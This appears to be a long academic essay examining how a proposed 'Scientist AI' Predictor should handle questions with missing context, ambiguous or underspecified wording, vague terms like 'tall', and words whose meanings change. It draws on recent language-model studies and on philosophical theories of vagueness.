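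With web search, models now do well on questions about current facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports about 95% accuracy for the best chatbots on news questions written daily, compared with roughly 60% for the best systems on a similar test in 2022. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that search raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of FreshQA questions from 69.4% to 85.7%. They also checked their tests' answer keys and found that in 76% of the cases where a key was wrong, the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

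Models do worse when they have to work out the date themselves. On a test of memory for long conversations, *RUMBA* (2026) found accuracy about 30 points lower for implicit time expressions than for explicit ones, even when the model had the entire dialogue. Some systems therefore first rewrite questions to depend less on context. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) instructs the model to convert phrases such as "next Friday" into calendar dates before it searches.

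A model can also rely on the wrong timestamp. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a date when the newer one was current. In one example, the older version has a hockey player in Columbus and the newer one has him in Boston. Each version came with a revision date and a supposed download date. Swapping only the download dates, so that the older version's matched the date in the question, lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 38 to 51 points across 595 pages. Telling the models to ignore download dates barely helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so stronger models may largely avoid the mistake. Still, "timestamp" in a communication act could mean when someone wrote, revised or downloaded a text, and the contextualization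 pipeline should distinguish these dates.

The Predictor's output depends only on the query, not on when the query is made. If a user leaves out the date, the present tense might refer to whenever the training data ended. Ordinary language models show something like this. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had 13 models continue phrases such as "In 2021 there" and noted the year at which "was" gave way to "is" or "will". On average, that year was within a year of the end of the training data. When told that it was some other year, the models stated that year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. Putting the date in the question itself is probably safer than stating it beforehand.

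When a question depends on a place but doesn't name it, models tend to answer for a default place. In *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the answer for the United States, although it would be correct for only 26% of the relevant places. Many of those responses also gave a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced the local one. When the questions named the country, American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models than in less accurate ones.

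Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about matters such as taxes and labor rights, without naming a country. By default, the models often compared several countries or kept to general principles. When told to give a single answer, they assumed American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. The Predictor always has to give a single answer, because its output is one number. It could average over countries instead of picking one, but the user couldn't tell from the number which it had done. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the location or state which one it has assumed. In Scientist AI, the code around the Predictor would have to do this.

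## Ambiguous and underspecified questions

A sentence can have several readings even when the user has supplied the speaker, time and place. In lexical ambiguity, one word has more than one meaning. "The bank will collapse in 2030" could be about a lender or the side of a river. In structural ambiguity, the same words group in two ways. "Police will stop the protesters with dogs" could mean that the police have the dogs or that the protesters do. In scope ambiguity, a word such as "not" could apply to more or less of the sentence. "All the reactors will not restart by 2030" can mean that none will restart or only that some won't. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 18 ambiguous structures in Chinese alone.

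"The new drug is more effective" is underspecified, because it doesn't say what the drug is more effective than. It isn't ambiguous, since none of its words has two relevant senses and its grammar is clear. A dictionary and a grammar book give a short list of readings for an ambiguous sentence, but the list for an underspecified one is open-ended because the missing piece depends on what the asker needs. People rarely notice the gap, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that they tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Researchers often call both problems "ambiguity", and many of their test questions are actually underspecified.

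### Averaging over readings

If the Predictor must return one number, the natural choice is an average over the readings $r$:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(\text{reading } r) \times P(r \text{ is true})$$

The formula assumes that what the asker means is no evidence about whether it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asker means "more effective than a placebo" with probability 0.6, and that this claim is true with probability 0.95. With probability 0.3 the asker means "than the standard treatment", which is true with probability 0.05. With probability 0.1 the comparison is with an older version of the drug, and the claim is true with probability 0.5. Then

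$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.635$$

The answer 0.635 is not correct for any reading of the question. A doctor deciding whether to move patients off the standard treatment should be told 0.05, and if she is told 0.635 instead, she may well move them.

The average is still well calibrated in one sense, because over many such questions about different drugs, what the asker meant would be true 63.5% of the time. But it contains very little information. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A system that assumes the most likely reading and answers 0.95 has an expected score of 0.33. The average has an expected score of 0.23, and a system that finds out what the asker means before answering has one of 0.07. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, which is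 better than assuming the most likely reading and only slightly worse than averaging.

Semantic coverage permits the answer 0.635, since the Predictor hasn't excluded any of the readings. But averaging can hide doubt about meaning. Suppose the doctor's reading has a weight of only 0.02 and is true with probability 0.9, while everything else she might have meant is true with probability 0.01. The average is about 0.03, which looks to her like a confident no, even though the Predictor hasn't excluded her reading.

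### Four ways to respond

Instead of releasing an average, the code around the Predictor could answer each reading separately, ask the user what she means, or abstain.

| Response | What the doctor gets | What the system needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.635 | The readings, their weights and the probability of each |
| Answer per reading | 0.95 against a placebo, 0.05 against the standard treatment, 0.5 against the older version | The readings and the probability of each, but no weights |
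| Ask | "More effective than what?", then 0.05 | A sign that the answer depends on the reading, and a person who can reply |
| Abstain | No number | A sign that the answer depends on the reading |

The Predictor is well suited to answering each reading separately, because each one, such as "The new drug is more effective than a placebo", is a statement with its own variable. However, the list must include the intended reading, and lists grow quickly, so three unclear points with three options each make 27 readings. Asking the doctor an open question, such as "More effective than what?", works even if the system didn't list the comparison the doctor has in mind. But when an automated check on another AI's actions uses an ambiguous word such as "harm" in its query, there is often nobody to ask.

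Bengio and colleagues include a special output, "noprediction", for abstention, which is returned by the code surrounding the Predictor and never by the Predictor. Their exact rule for returning it depends on predicted harm. They also recommend uncertainty or abstention when the data only weakly constrain a statement's meaning, but they don't explain how the code would detect this. Without a way to detect it, the system can't abstain or ask for clarification at the right moments, and it will release the average by default.

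### Whether models notice and ask

The standard test set for ambiguous questions is AmbigQA, from 2020. It takes questions that people typed into Google and, where a question has several plausible answers, gives a more specific version for each. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" became a question about the recording (Merry Clayton) and another about the tour (Lisa Fischer). *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that more than half of AmbigQA's questions had several plausible answers. It also cites the paper on AmbiEnt, a 2023 test of ambiguous sentences, for the finding that models often do worse when a question has several interpretations. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used a language model to sort the questions in several widely used benchmarks, and the model classed between 16% and more than 50% of them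 as underspecified.

Su and Cardie gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized well over half of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When given just the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models that requested clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less.

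Newer models aren't much better by default. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11% of these queries. To train a model to ask, Zhang and colleagues removed details from complete requests. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article became "Help me work on this article". After training, a mid-sized open model asked for the missing information on over 88% of the vague requests, and it didn't start asking needless questions about complete ones. Models therefore seem to ask so rarely mostly because their training rewards direct answers.

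Telling a model to ask more is a poor substitute for that training. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, paired models with a simulated user who had one reading in mind and revealed it only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation without special instructions. When they instructed it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, the number of wrong assumptions fell to 0.28, but the model also asked 1.83 repeated questions per conversation and its accuracy dropped from 63% to 60%. A prompt they refined using records of such mistakes worked better, raising the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions from 32% to 39%.

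*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate phones, found that the assistants often failed to recognize that they needed to ask a question but phrased the questions they did ask almost perfectly, so wording doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

Users may not notice the resulting errors. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed or obscured key details in requests to AI research agents. Even one missing detail often made the agents' reports cover less of what the user needed, especially if that detail had limited the scope of the request. The accuracy of the citations didn't change significantly, so a reader who checked them could easily miss that the report answered a different question.

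### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

A probability of 0.635 could mean that the question is unclear, or that it is clear and the evidence is mixed. The user should clarify the question in the first case and look for more evidence in the second. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced a way to tell these cases apart. A model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one. If the answers differ, the question is probably ambiguous. Any doubt that remains within a single version is about the answer rather than the question's meaning.

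The drug example shows how to measure this. Let $H(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. It is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 at certainty. Subtracting the average uncertainty within the readings from the total leaves the part due to the question:

$$H(0.635) - \left[0.6\,H(0.95) + 0.3\,H(0.05) + 0.1\,H(0.5)\right] \approx 0.95 - 0.36 = 0.59$$

Learning what the asker meant would thus remove, on average, more than half of the uncertainty.

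The measure can mislead because it depends on the model's answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with little knowledge may make the same guess for every version of a question, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer differently when two versions mean the same thing, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. The paper's method therefore ignores the answers, groups the clarified versions by meaning, and measures how widely the weights are spread over the groups. For the drug question, this gives 1.30 bits.

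Given one ambiguous and one clear question, the best method without answers ranked the ambiguous one higher about 63% of the time, averaged over three test sets. The best method with answers reached 61%, and guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the answers also meant the models generated 4 to 26 times less text. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, so the latest models may do better, but at 63%, a system using the score would often ask users a needless question or fail to ask a necessary one.

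For a yes-or-no Predictor, there is also a case for keeping the answers. "What is the tallest building in the world?" can refer to height to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the same building may be tallest by both measures. Nahum and colleagues still count this as ambiguity because the difference could matter later in the conversation, though they acknowledge that it is irrelevant if the user only wants the immediate answer. Users would soon be annoyed by a system that interrupted them over every such difference.

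Models also confuse their own ignorance with ambiguity. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested six models that, by default, asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of AmbigQA questions. They sampled ten answers to each question from a model, then showed it those answers and had it choose whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by 18.5 points on average, partly because models declined questions they would have got wrong. But when a model's sampled answers named different actors for one role, it sometimes invented other adaptations of the film to explain the disagreement, then asked the user which one they meant. Only 54% to 77% of the questions on which models asked for clarification were ambiguous, depending on the model and method, compared with about 58% of all the questions.

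*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to filter out invented readings. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question to fit each one, and then answers the clarified questions from scratch. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again in response to its clarified question. The model should abstain if no answer passes this test, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if several do.

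Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Under their rule, a model with information about only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film the user means. This makes some sense for a chatbot that has no other answer to give, but it would be a mistake in Scientist AI. Semantic coverage requires the Predictor to keep the 1967 film as a possible reading even if it can't predict who voiced the snake in that film.

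Some apparent failures are probably errors in the test. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 once to list every plausible answer to each question, using a score out of 100 that penalizes both missing and extra answers. It scored 68 on questions they had checked by hand and 47 on ordinary AmbigQA questions. They attribute the general gap between the two sets mainly to mistakes in AmbigQA's annotations.

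### Whose readings get the weight

A system that found every reading would still need weights to average them. One objection to the whole approach is therefore that an underspecified query may have no unique correct probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that a prior, a dataset and a query determine a single number, $P_n(y \mid x)$, provided that the prior gives the context and data together a probability above zero. But different priors over what people mean can give different numbers. If the people asking about the drug were mostly doctors, the weights might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer would be 0.185 instead of 0.635. Two systems with these weights would agree on everything about the drug, so no clinical trial could show which answer was correct.

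Researchers have taken the weights from several sources. Nahum and colleagues count how often a model generates each reading, or ask the model how plausible each one is. Their example is "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", where the American reading is likelier than the Canadian or Australian one. This ranking is reasonable for English speakers in general but wrong for most people in Toronto. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses test sets whose "true" distribution over answers comes from how often words occur together in large text collections. Such counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from what they ask about. AmbigQA's annotators worked out the possible readings afterwards from Wikipedia and couldn't know what the original searchers had meant. Baan and colleagues also describe the dataset as very US-centered.

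Agreement between models is weak evidence that they have weighted a question's possible readings correctly. *ABISS* (2026), a test of ambiguous database questions, found that models that answered without asking for clarification tended to choose the same default reading, and that models asked less often when this default was strong. A user who means something unusual is therefore less likely to get a clarifying question, and consulting a second model probably won't help.

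In Scientist AI, the weights may not reflect how often people use each reading. The readings compete for a string's single variable, so more data usually makes one of them dominate. Suppose 60 records of the drug sentence come from people who mean "than a placebo" and 30 from people who mean "than the standard treatment". If each record favors its author's reading by 0.85 bits and nothing else in the model explains the difference, the placebo reading leads by about 25 bits, or more than 30 million to one. The Predictor has then practically ruled out the reading that a third of these people intend.

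One way around this is to ask about the doctor as well as the drug. "What this doctor meant when she typed the sentence is true" is either true or false, provided she had a definite comparison in mind. The weight on each reading is then the probability that she meant it, and ordinary evidence, such as her job or her previous question, helps estimate that. So the objection holds for the bare sentence, but much less once the Predictor is also told who asked it and why. The prior still influences the answer, as it does for any question put to the Predictor. If the doctor had no particular comparison in mind, she has to choose one before the question has an answer.

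## Vague words and what a probability of 0.5 can mean

A question can have one agreed meaning and still have no clear answer. Suppose someone asks whether Tek, who is 178 cm, is tall, and explains that she means "tall for an adult man in Montreal". People will still hesitate, even though they know his height and what the question means. "Tall" is vague, meaning it has borderline cases that no further facts about the person would settle. Choosing one sense of a word doesn't remove its vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful". Someone who decides that it means emotional harm will still meet borderline cases.

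The Greek philosopher Eubulides posed a paradox about vagueness in the fourth century BCE. A pile of 100,000 grains of wheat is a heap. If a pile of $n$ grains is a heap, then so is a pile of $n-1$, because a single grain can't make the difference. Applying this rule 100,000 times leads to the conclusion that zero grains make a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. The same reasoning works for height. A man of 200 cm is tall, and a man one millimeter shorter than a tall man is also tall. Applying this rule 500 times leads to the conclusion that a man of 150 cm is tall.

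### What the number would measure

Suppose the Predictor returns 0.5 for "Tek is tall". Each of the main solutions to the sorites gives this number a different meaning.

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that "tall" has a sharp cutoff that nobody can discover. If he is right, one of the 500 steps goes from a tall man to one who isn't tall. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, explain that the cutoff stays hidden because a pile just above the line for a heap looks the same to us as a pile just below it. Under epistemicism, 0.5 is an ordinary probability, the chance that the hidden cutoff is no higher than 178 cm.

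In Kit Fine's supervaluationism, a sentence containing a vague word like "tall" is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate this with three possible cutoffs, 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall and a man of 170 cm isn't, while "He is tall" is neither true nor false of a man of 179 cm. Each way of making the word precise has a sharp cutoff somewhere, so the rule behind the sorites is false, although no particular height is the cutoff. Fine's theory doesn't supply a number like 0.5, but one can add weights to the possible cutoffs. With equal weights, the man of 179 cm gets one third, because he is tall on only one of the three cutoffs. On Fine's theory "He is tall" certainly isn't true of him, so one third isn't the chance that it is true.

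Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, so that 0.5 measures how close Tek is to being a clear case. On the usual version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts, but Dorothy Edgington's degrees, which she calls verities, follow the rules of probability. If "Tek is tall" and "Tek is thin" each have degree 0.5, the usual version gives "Tek is tall and thin" 0.5, while Edgington's gives it 0.25 if the two are independent. Her version also explains why the sorites is tempting. If each of the 500 steps falls short of complete truth by 0.002, every step seems true, but the shortfalls can add up to 1 and make the conclusion completely false.

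Stephen Schiffer explains vagueness in terms of a special kind of belief. Wright (2006) explains in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief* that Schiffer distinguishes it from the standard partial belief of someone who is merely unsure of the facts. On Schiffer's account, someone who half-believes in this special way both that Tek is tall and that he is thin can half-believe that he is tall and thin. Wright later expressed broad sympathy with Schiffer in *On the Characterization of Borderline Cases*, but denied that understanding a vague concept essentially involves this kind of belief.

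Hartry Field holds that to regard a question as having no determinate answer is to have little confidence in either answer. Someone who is sure that Tek is borderline could then give "Tek is tall" and "Tek is not tall" a credence near 0 each, rather than 0.5, while remaining certain that he is one or the other. According to Dietz, Field presents this as a constraint on degrees of belief that doesn't follow from the logic of indefiniteness.

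A Predictor that matched its target, the posterior, could not behave as Field or Schiffer describes. The posterior obeys the ordinary rules of probability, so the probabilities of "Tek is tall" and "Tek is not tall" must add up to 1.

### Two men and a tape measure

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, contrasts Tek, whose height we know, with Tom, the grown son of two friends, whom we have never seen. We can guess Tom's height from his parents'. A single formula covers both men. Let $p(h)$ describe how likely each height $h$ is, and let $\theta$ be the cutoff for "tall". Then

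$$P(\text{tall}) = \int p(h)\,P(\theta \le h)\,dh$$

For each possible height, the formula takes the probability that the cutoff is no higher than that, and then averages over the heights.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Tek is exactly 178 cm tall and the cutoff follows a bell curve centered on 178 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Half of the curve lies below 178 cm, so the answer is 0.5. For Tom, suppose everyone agrees on a cutoff of 178 cm, but his height follows the same bell curve. The answer is again 0.5.

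Measuring Tom and Tek changes only the probability for Tom. If he turns out to be 181 cm, it becomes 1, and if he is 174 cm, it becomes 0. Measuring Tek again gives 178 cm and leaves the probability at 0.5.

The problem isn't special to 0.5. When height and cutoff both follow bell curves and are independent, with centers $m_h$ and $m_\theta$ and spreads $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_\theta$, the integral becomes

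$$P(\text{tall}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_h - m_\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The two spreads enter only through the sum of their squares. For a man whose expected height is 181 cm, the answer is 0.73 if we know his height and the cutoff has a spread of 5. It is also 0.73 if the cutoff is fixed and his height has a spread of 5, or if the spreads are 3 and 4. Nobody could work backwards from 0.73 to find out which of these was the case.

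The formula also fits several of the theories. An epistemicist can read $P(\theta \le h)$ as the chance that a hidden cutoff is below $h$, and a supervaluationist can read it as the weight of the acceptable cutoffs below $h$. Nicholas Smith, who believes in degrees of truth, equates a person's degree of belief with the expected degree of truth. This amounts to reading $P(\theta \le h)$ as the degree to which someone of height $h$ is tall.

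Keefe objects that Smith's account doesn't let people differ in their degree of belief when they know the same facts. Suppose Bob and Cam can both see exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob uses the word "tall" more freely and is more inclined to call him tall. Smith's account gives them the same degree of belief, namely the degree to which Tek is actually tall. Keefe's objection is about human belief, but the Predictor has a related problem. It has to learn about "tall" from the records of people like Bob and Cam, and no instrument measures which of them is closer to the true degree.

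### Bets, evidence and scores

Two people can bet on whether Tom is tall and settle the bet with a tape measure. To bet on Tek, they need a judge or a written cutoff, and then they are betting on the judge or the rule. This affects the usual argument for making credences add up to 1. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if Tek is tall and another pays a dollar if he isn't. Someone who follows Field might pay very little for the pair. That means passing up a certain profit only if one of the tickets has to pay, and a bookmaker might reasonably refuse to pay on either.

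The two men also differ in whether measuring them is worth paying for. Measuring Tom removes a full bit of uncertainty, while measuring Tek removes none. A third man, Ned, falls in between. His height and cutoff both have a spread of 5 cm around 178 cm, so his answer is also 0.5, but measuring him would remove 0.28 bits on average. An official who asks whether a river is "seriously polluted" and gets 0.5 might need to collect more water samples or decide what counts as serious.

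Evidence about how people use the word could change Tek's number, though not always for the better. Suppose the records show the personal cutoffs of 10,000 speakers, with a mean of 178 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. In one causal model, these are noisy guesses at a single true cutoff. The Predictor could then estimate that cutoff to within about 0.05 cm and would become practically certain that a man of 178.5 cm is tall, although 46% of the speakers would deny it. In another model, the cutoff that makes the sentence true is one more draw from the same distribution, and the probability that he is tall is 0.54. Both models predict what the speakers say equally well, so the records can't distinguish between them, and the answer depends on the prior.

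Scoring is even harder. The squared-distance score needs an outcome of 1 or 0, and Tek's height, unlike Tom's, doesn't determine one. Leaving borderline cases out of the test removes any penalty for overconfidence about them, since a system that answered 0.99 to all of them would score the same as one that answered 0.5. A panel of judges could decide the outcomes, but the system would then be predicting what the judges say, which Scientist AI is supposed to keep separate from what is true.

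Bengio and colleagues can define their training objective without outcomes, because it compares the Predictor with the posterior. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so testers would normally check the Predictor's calibration against outcomes, which they don't have for borderline cases.

### How listeners could infer a cutoff

The calculations so far have assumed a spread of cutoffs. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman's Bayesian model of adjectives derives such a spread from how people communicate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites their work as an account of how vague words can inform listeners despite having no definite boundaries.

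The model starts with a simple listener who knows the cutoff and, on hearing "He is tall", discards all heights below it. A speaker who knows the man's height chooses between saying "He is tall" and saying nothing. She tends to use the word when it would lead the simple listener toward the true height by enough to justify the effort. A more sophisticated listener doesn't know the cutoff, so he reasons about the speaker and infers the height and the cutoff together:

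$$P(h, \theta \mid \text{"tall"}) \propto P(h)\,P(\theta)\,S(\text{"tall"} \mid h, \theta)$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the speaker would use the word. If the cutoff were 150 cm, "tall" would apply to nearly every man and give the listener almost no information, so the speaker would seldom use it. If it were 205 cm, the word would be very informative but almost never true. The most plausible cutoffs lie in between, somewhat above the average height, and they are higher when the conversation is about basketball players. The model also reproduces Edgington's treatment of the sorites, because each small step is very probable but a long chain of them isn't.

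These cutoffs describe how a listener interprets a remark. They don't imply a further fact about whether Tek, at exactly 178 cm, is really tall. The Predictor could still learn a lot from such remarks. Suppose it expects a man to be 175 cm, with a spread of 7 cm, and a friend says he is tall. If the cutoff is 178 cm, with a spread of 5 cm, and the remark shows only that the man reaches it, his expected height rises to about 181 cm. A user choosing a bed for him could then ask how likely he is to be over 190 cm, which someone could check with a tape measure.

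### People who accept "tall and not tall"

Under the ordinary rules of probability, the conjunction of a sentence and its negation has probability 0, because they can't both be true. Many people don't treat vague words that way. Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up and asked them to mark sentences about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell". For the man who was 5′11″ (about 180 cm), 46.1% of the students marked "tall" true and 25.0% marked "not tall" true. But 44.7% marked "tall and not tall" true, slightly more than the 40.8% who marked it false, and 53.9% marked "neither tall nor not tall" true. About a third of those who marked "tall and not tall" true marked "tall" and "not tall" each false.

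Only 9.2% chose "can't tell" for the plain sentence that he was tall. Alxatib and Pelletier take this as evidence against the idea that people treat vagueness as ignorance, since people who thought there was a hidden answer should have chosen that option more often. Epistemicists can reply that speakers may not realize they are ignorant of the cutoff. The result is better evidence about how people think of "tall" than about whether the word has a cutoff.

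In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive pair. Each student rated their agreement with one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", from 1 to 7 for every pair. Average agreement was highest for a pair in the middle, at 4.1. This average understates how strongly individual students agreed, because they gave their highest ratings to different pairs. Students' highest rating was most often 7, full agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the usual theory of degrees, on which a contradiction is at most half true. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions should.

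The students might have changed what they meant by "near" halfway through the sentence. Ripley therefore gave some of them "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once, and their ratings also peaked in the middle. He argues that this is evidence against treating "near" like "you", whose reference can change between two uses but not within one.

Alxatib and Pelletier think people switch between a strict and a lenient sense of "tall". "He is tall", on its own, suggests he is tall by every acceptable standard. "He is tall and not tall" would make no sense if read that strictly, so people take it to mean he is tall by some standards and not by others. Égré (2017) derives similar patterns from a model in which people perceive heights with some noise and compare them with a personal criterion.

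In Scientist AI, the English sentence "Tom is tall and not tall" could have its own variable, which would mean that Tom is borderline tall and might have a probability of 0.9. The formal conjunction of "Tom is tall" and its negation would still have probability 0, so the code around the Predictor would have to avoid translating the English sentence into that conjunction.

### Language models and vague words

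Vague instructions cause trouble for language models. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, converted words for intensity into numeric actions. The model kept the rough order of the words but lost the finer distinctions. When it could see the current settings, they influenced its choice more than the word did. Near the limits of what was possible, it shifted between hedging, acting and abstaining. Making its outputs more random spread the numbers out but didn't restore the distinctions. The experiment tested only one model and had no human baseline, so people may blur some of the same distinctions.

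*VAQUUM* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on vague quantifiers such as "few" and "many". It measured the probability that a model would produce a statement about an image, the accuracy score the model gave the statement when asked, and the model's choices in a multiple-choice test. The models agreed with human judgments to some extent, but how closely depended on the method. A probability taken from a language model may therefore not measure how well people think a vague word fits.

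Some researchers work directly with human ratings. *TRAVELER* (2025), a test of reasoning about time, includes questions with words such as "recently" and uses a survey in which native English speakers rated how well such words fit events from various times in the past. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) lets the meaning of these words vary with the type of event. Such ratings can show whether a model uses "recently" as people do, but not whether a borderline event really was recent.

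### Determinate statements, and two numbers instead of one

The rule that every statement must describe a determinate property of the world would, if applied strictly, exclude most useful questions. Mahtani (2018) notes in *Vagueness* that we have to look to logic and mathematics to find precise terms. Even the sentence about rain in Montreal would break the rule, because a few drops are a borderline case of rain.

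A more lenient rule would admit a vague sentence whenever the facts make it clearly true or clearly false. Contextualization couldn't use this rule to sort sentences in advance, because the words alone don't determine which ones qualify. "Tom is tall" would qualify if Tom is 200 cm but not if he is 178 cm, and someone who asks whether Tom is tall usually doesn't know his height.

If the design admits the sentence anyway, its variable is either 1 or 0 in every possible world, including those where Tom is 178 cm. This is the formal part of epistemicism, and Bengio and colleagues adopt it without arguing for hidden cutoffs. They could keep the mathematics and reject hidden cutoffs by treating worlds that differ only in the cutoff as different ways to make "tall" precise. Users would then need to know that the Predictor's output is no longer simply the probability that the sentence is true.

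Often the difference is too small to matter, as with freezing rain in Montreal. If Tom's expected height is 195 cm, with a spread of 5 cm, moving the cutoff for "tall" from 170 to 186 cm changes the answer by less than 0.04. A single probability is therefore enough for Tom, but not for the three men for whom the answer is 0.5.

For them, the system could report the probability that the man is definitely tall and the probability that he is definitely not tall. The remainder is the probability that he is borderline. Suppose a man is definitely tall if at least 95% of the weight is on cutoffs below his height, and definitely not tall if at least 95% is on cutoffs above it. For Tek and Ned, the borderline zone then runs from about 170 to 186 cm. Tom has no borderline zone because his cutoff is fixed.

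| | Single answer | Definitely tall | Definitely not tall | Borderline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tek: known height, vague cutoff | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tom: unknown height, fixed cutoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ned: unknown height, vague cutoff | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The two numbers show that Tom needs measuring and that Tek's case needs a decision about the word. They also make it possible again to score answers against outcomes, because the code around the Predictor could ask whether Ned is at least 186 cm and whether he is under 170 cm. Both questions are at least as precise as a tape measure, and the Predictor could answer them without any change to its design.

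The choice of 95% is arbitrary, and "definitely tall" has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. A man of 185.9 cm falls in the borderline zone and a man of 186.3 cm doesn't, although nobody would describe them differently. The method also needs a scale, such as height. Alxatib and Pelletier point out that "religion" is vague along many dimensions at once, and there may be no way to compare movements across them. For such words the designers have no equivalent of the two heights to put into the questions, so they would have to describe the clear cases on each side some other way.

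## Words whose meaning changes over time

People sometimes settle a borderline case by changing the word's definition. In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which schoolbooks had listed as the ninth planet since the 1930s. "Pluto is a planet" was true in a textbook from 1990 and false in most textbooks from 2010, although Pluto itself had not changed.

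The vote was a deliberate redefinition, with a known date and a written rule. Most words change meaning more slowly and without an announcement. "Broadcast" meant scattering seed by hand long before it meant sending out radio programs. Linguists call this semantic drift. (In his talk, Bengio worried about a different kind of drift, in which the model's own variables change meaning.) Words also change meaning when scientists replace a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, "planet" covered the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's. Beliefs about how the heavens work changed along with the word, which makes it harder to separate the word's meaning from the facts.

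### One variable for Pluto

The IAU (2006) defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because thousands of other icy bodies orbit in the same region.

Suppose a dataset has 100 records from 1990 in which sources assert "Pluto is a planet" and 100 from 2010 in which sources deny it. The records have timestamps, but they all refer to one variable. Suppose also that each source is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Whichever value the variable has, half the sources are wrong. Encoding each correct record takes about 0.07 bits and each wrong one about 4.3, so all 200 take about 440 bits. If something changed between 1990 and 2010, all 200 sources could be right, and their records would take only about 15 bits plus the length of a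 description of the change. The total would be much shorter even if that description took 100 bits.

The model still has to infer what changed. Pluto itself might have changed, but astronomers measured the same orbit before and after. Or everyone in 1990 might have made the same mistake, which takes far fewer bits to describe than 100 separate mistakes. This explanation has some merit, since astronomers in 1990 didn't yet know how many neighbors Pluto had. However, they discovered many of those neighbors years before the vote, and most textbooks kept listing nine planets.

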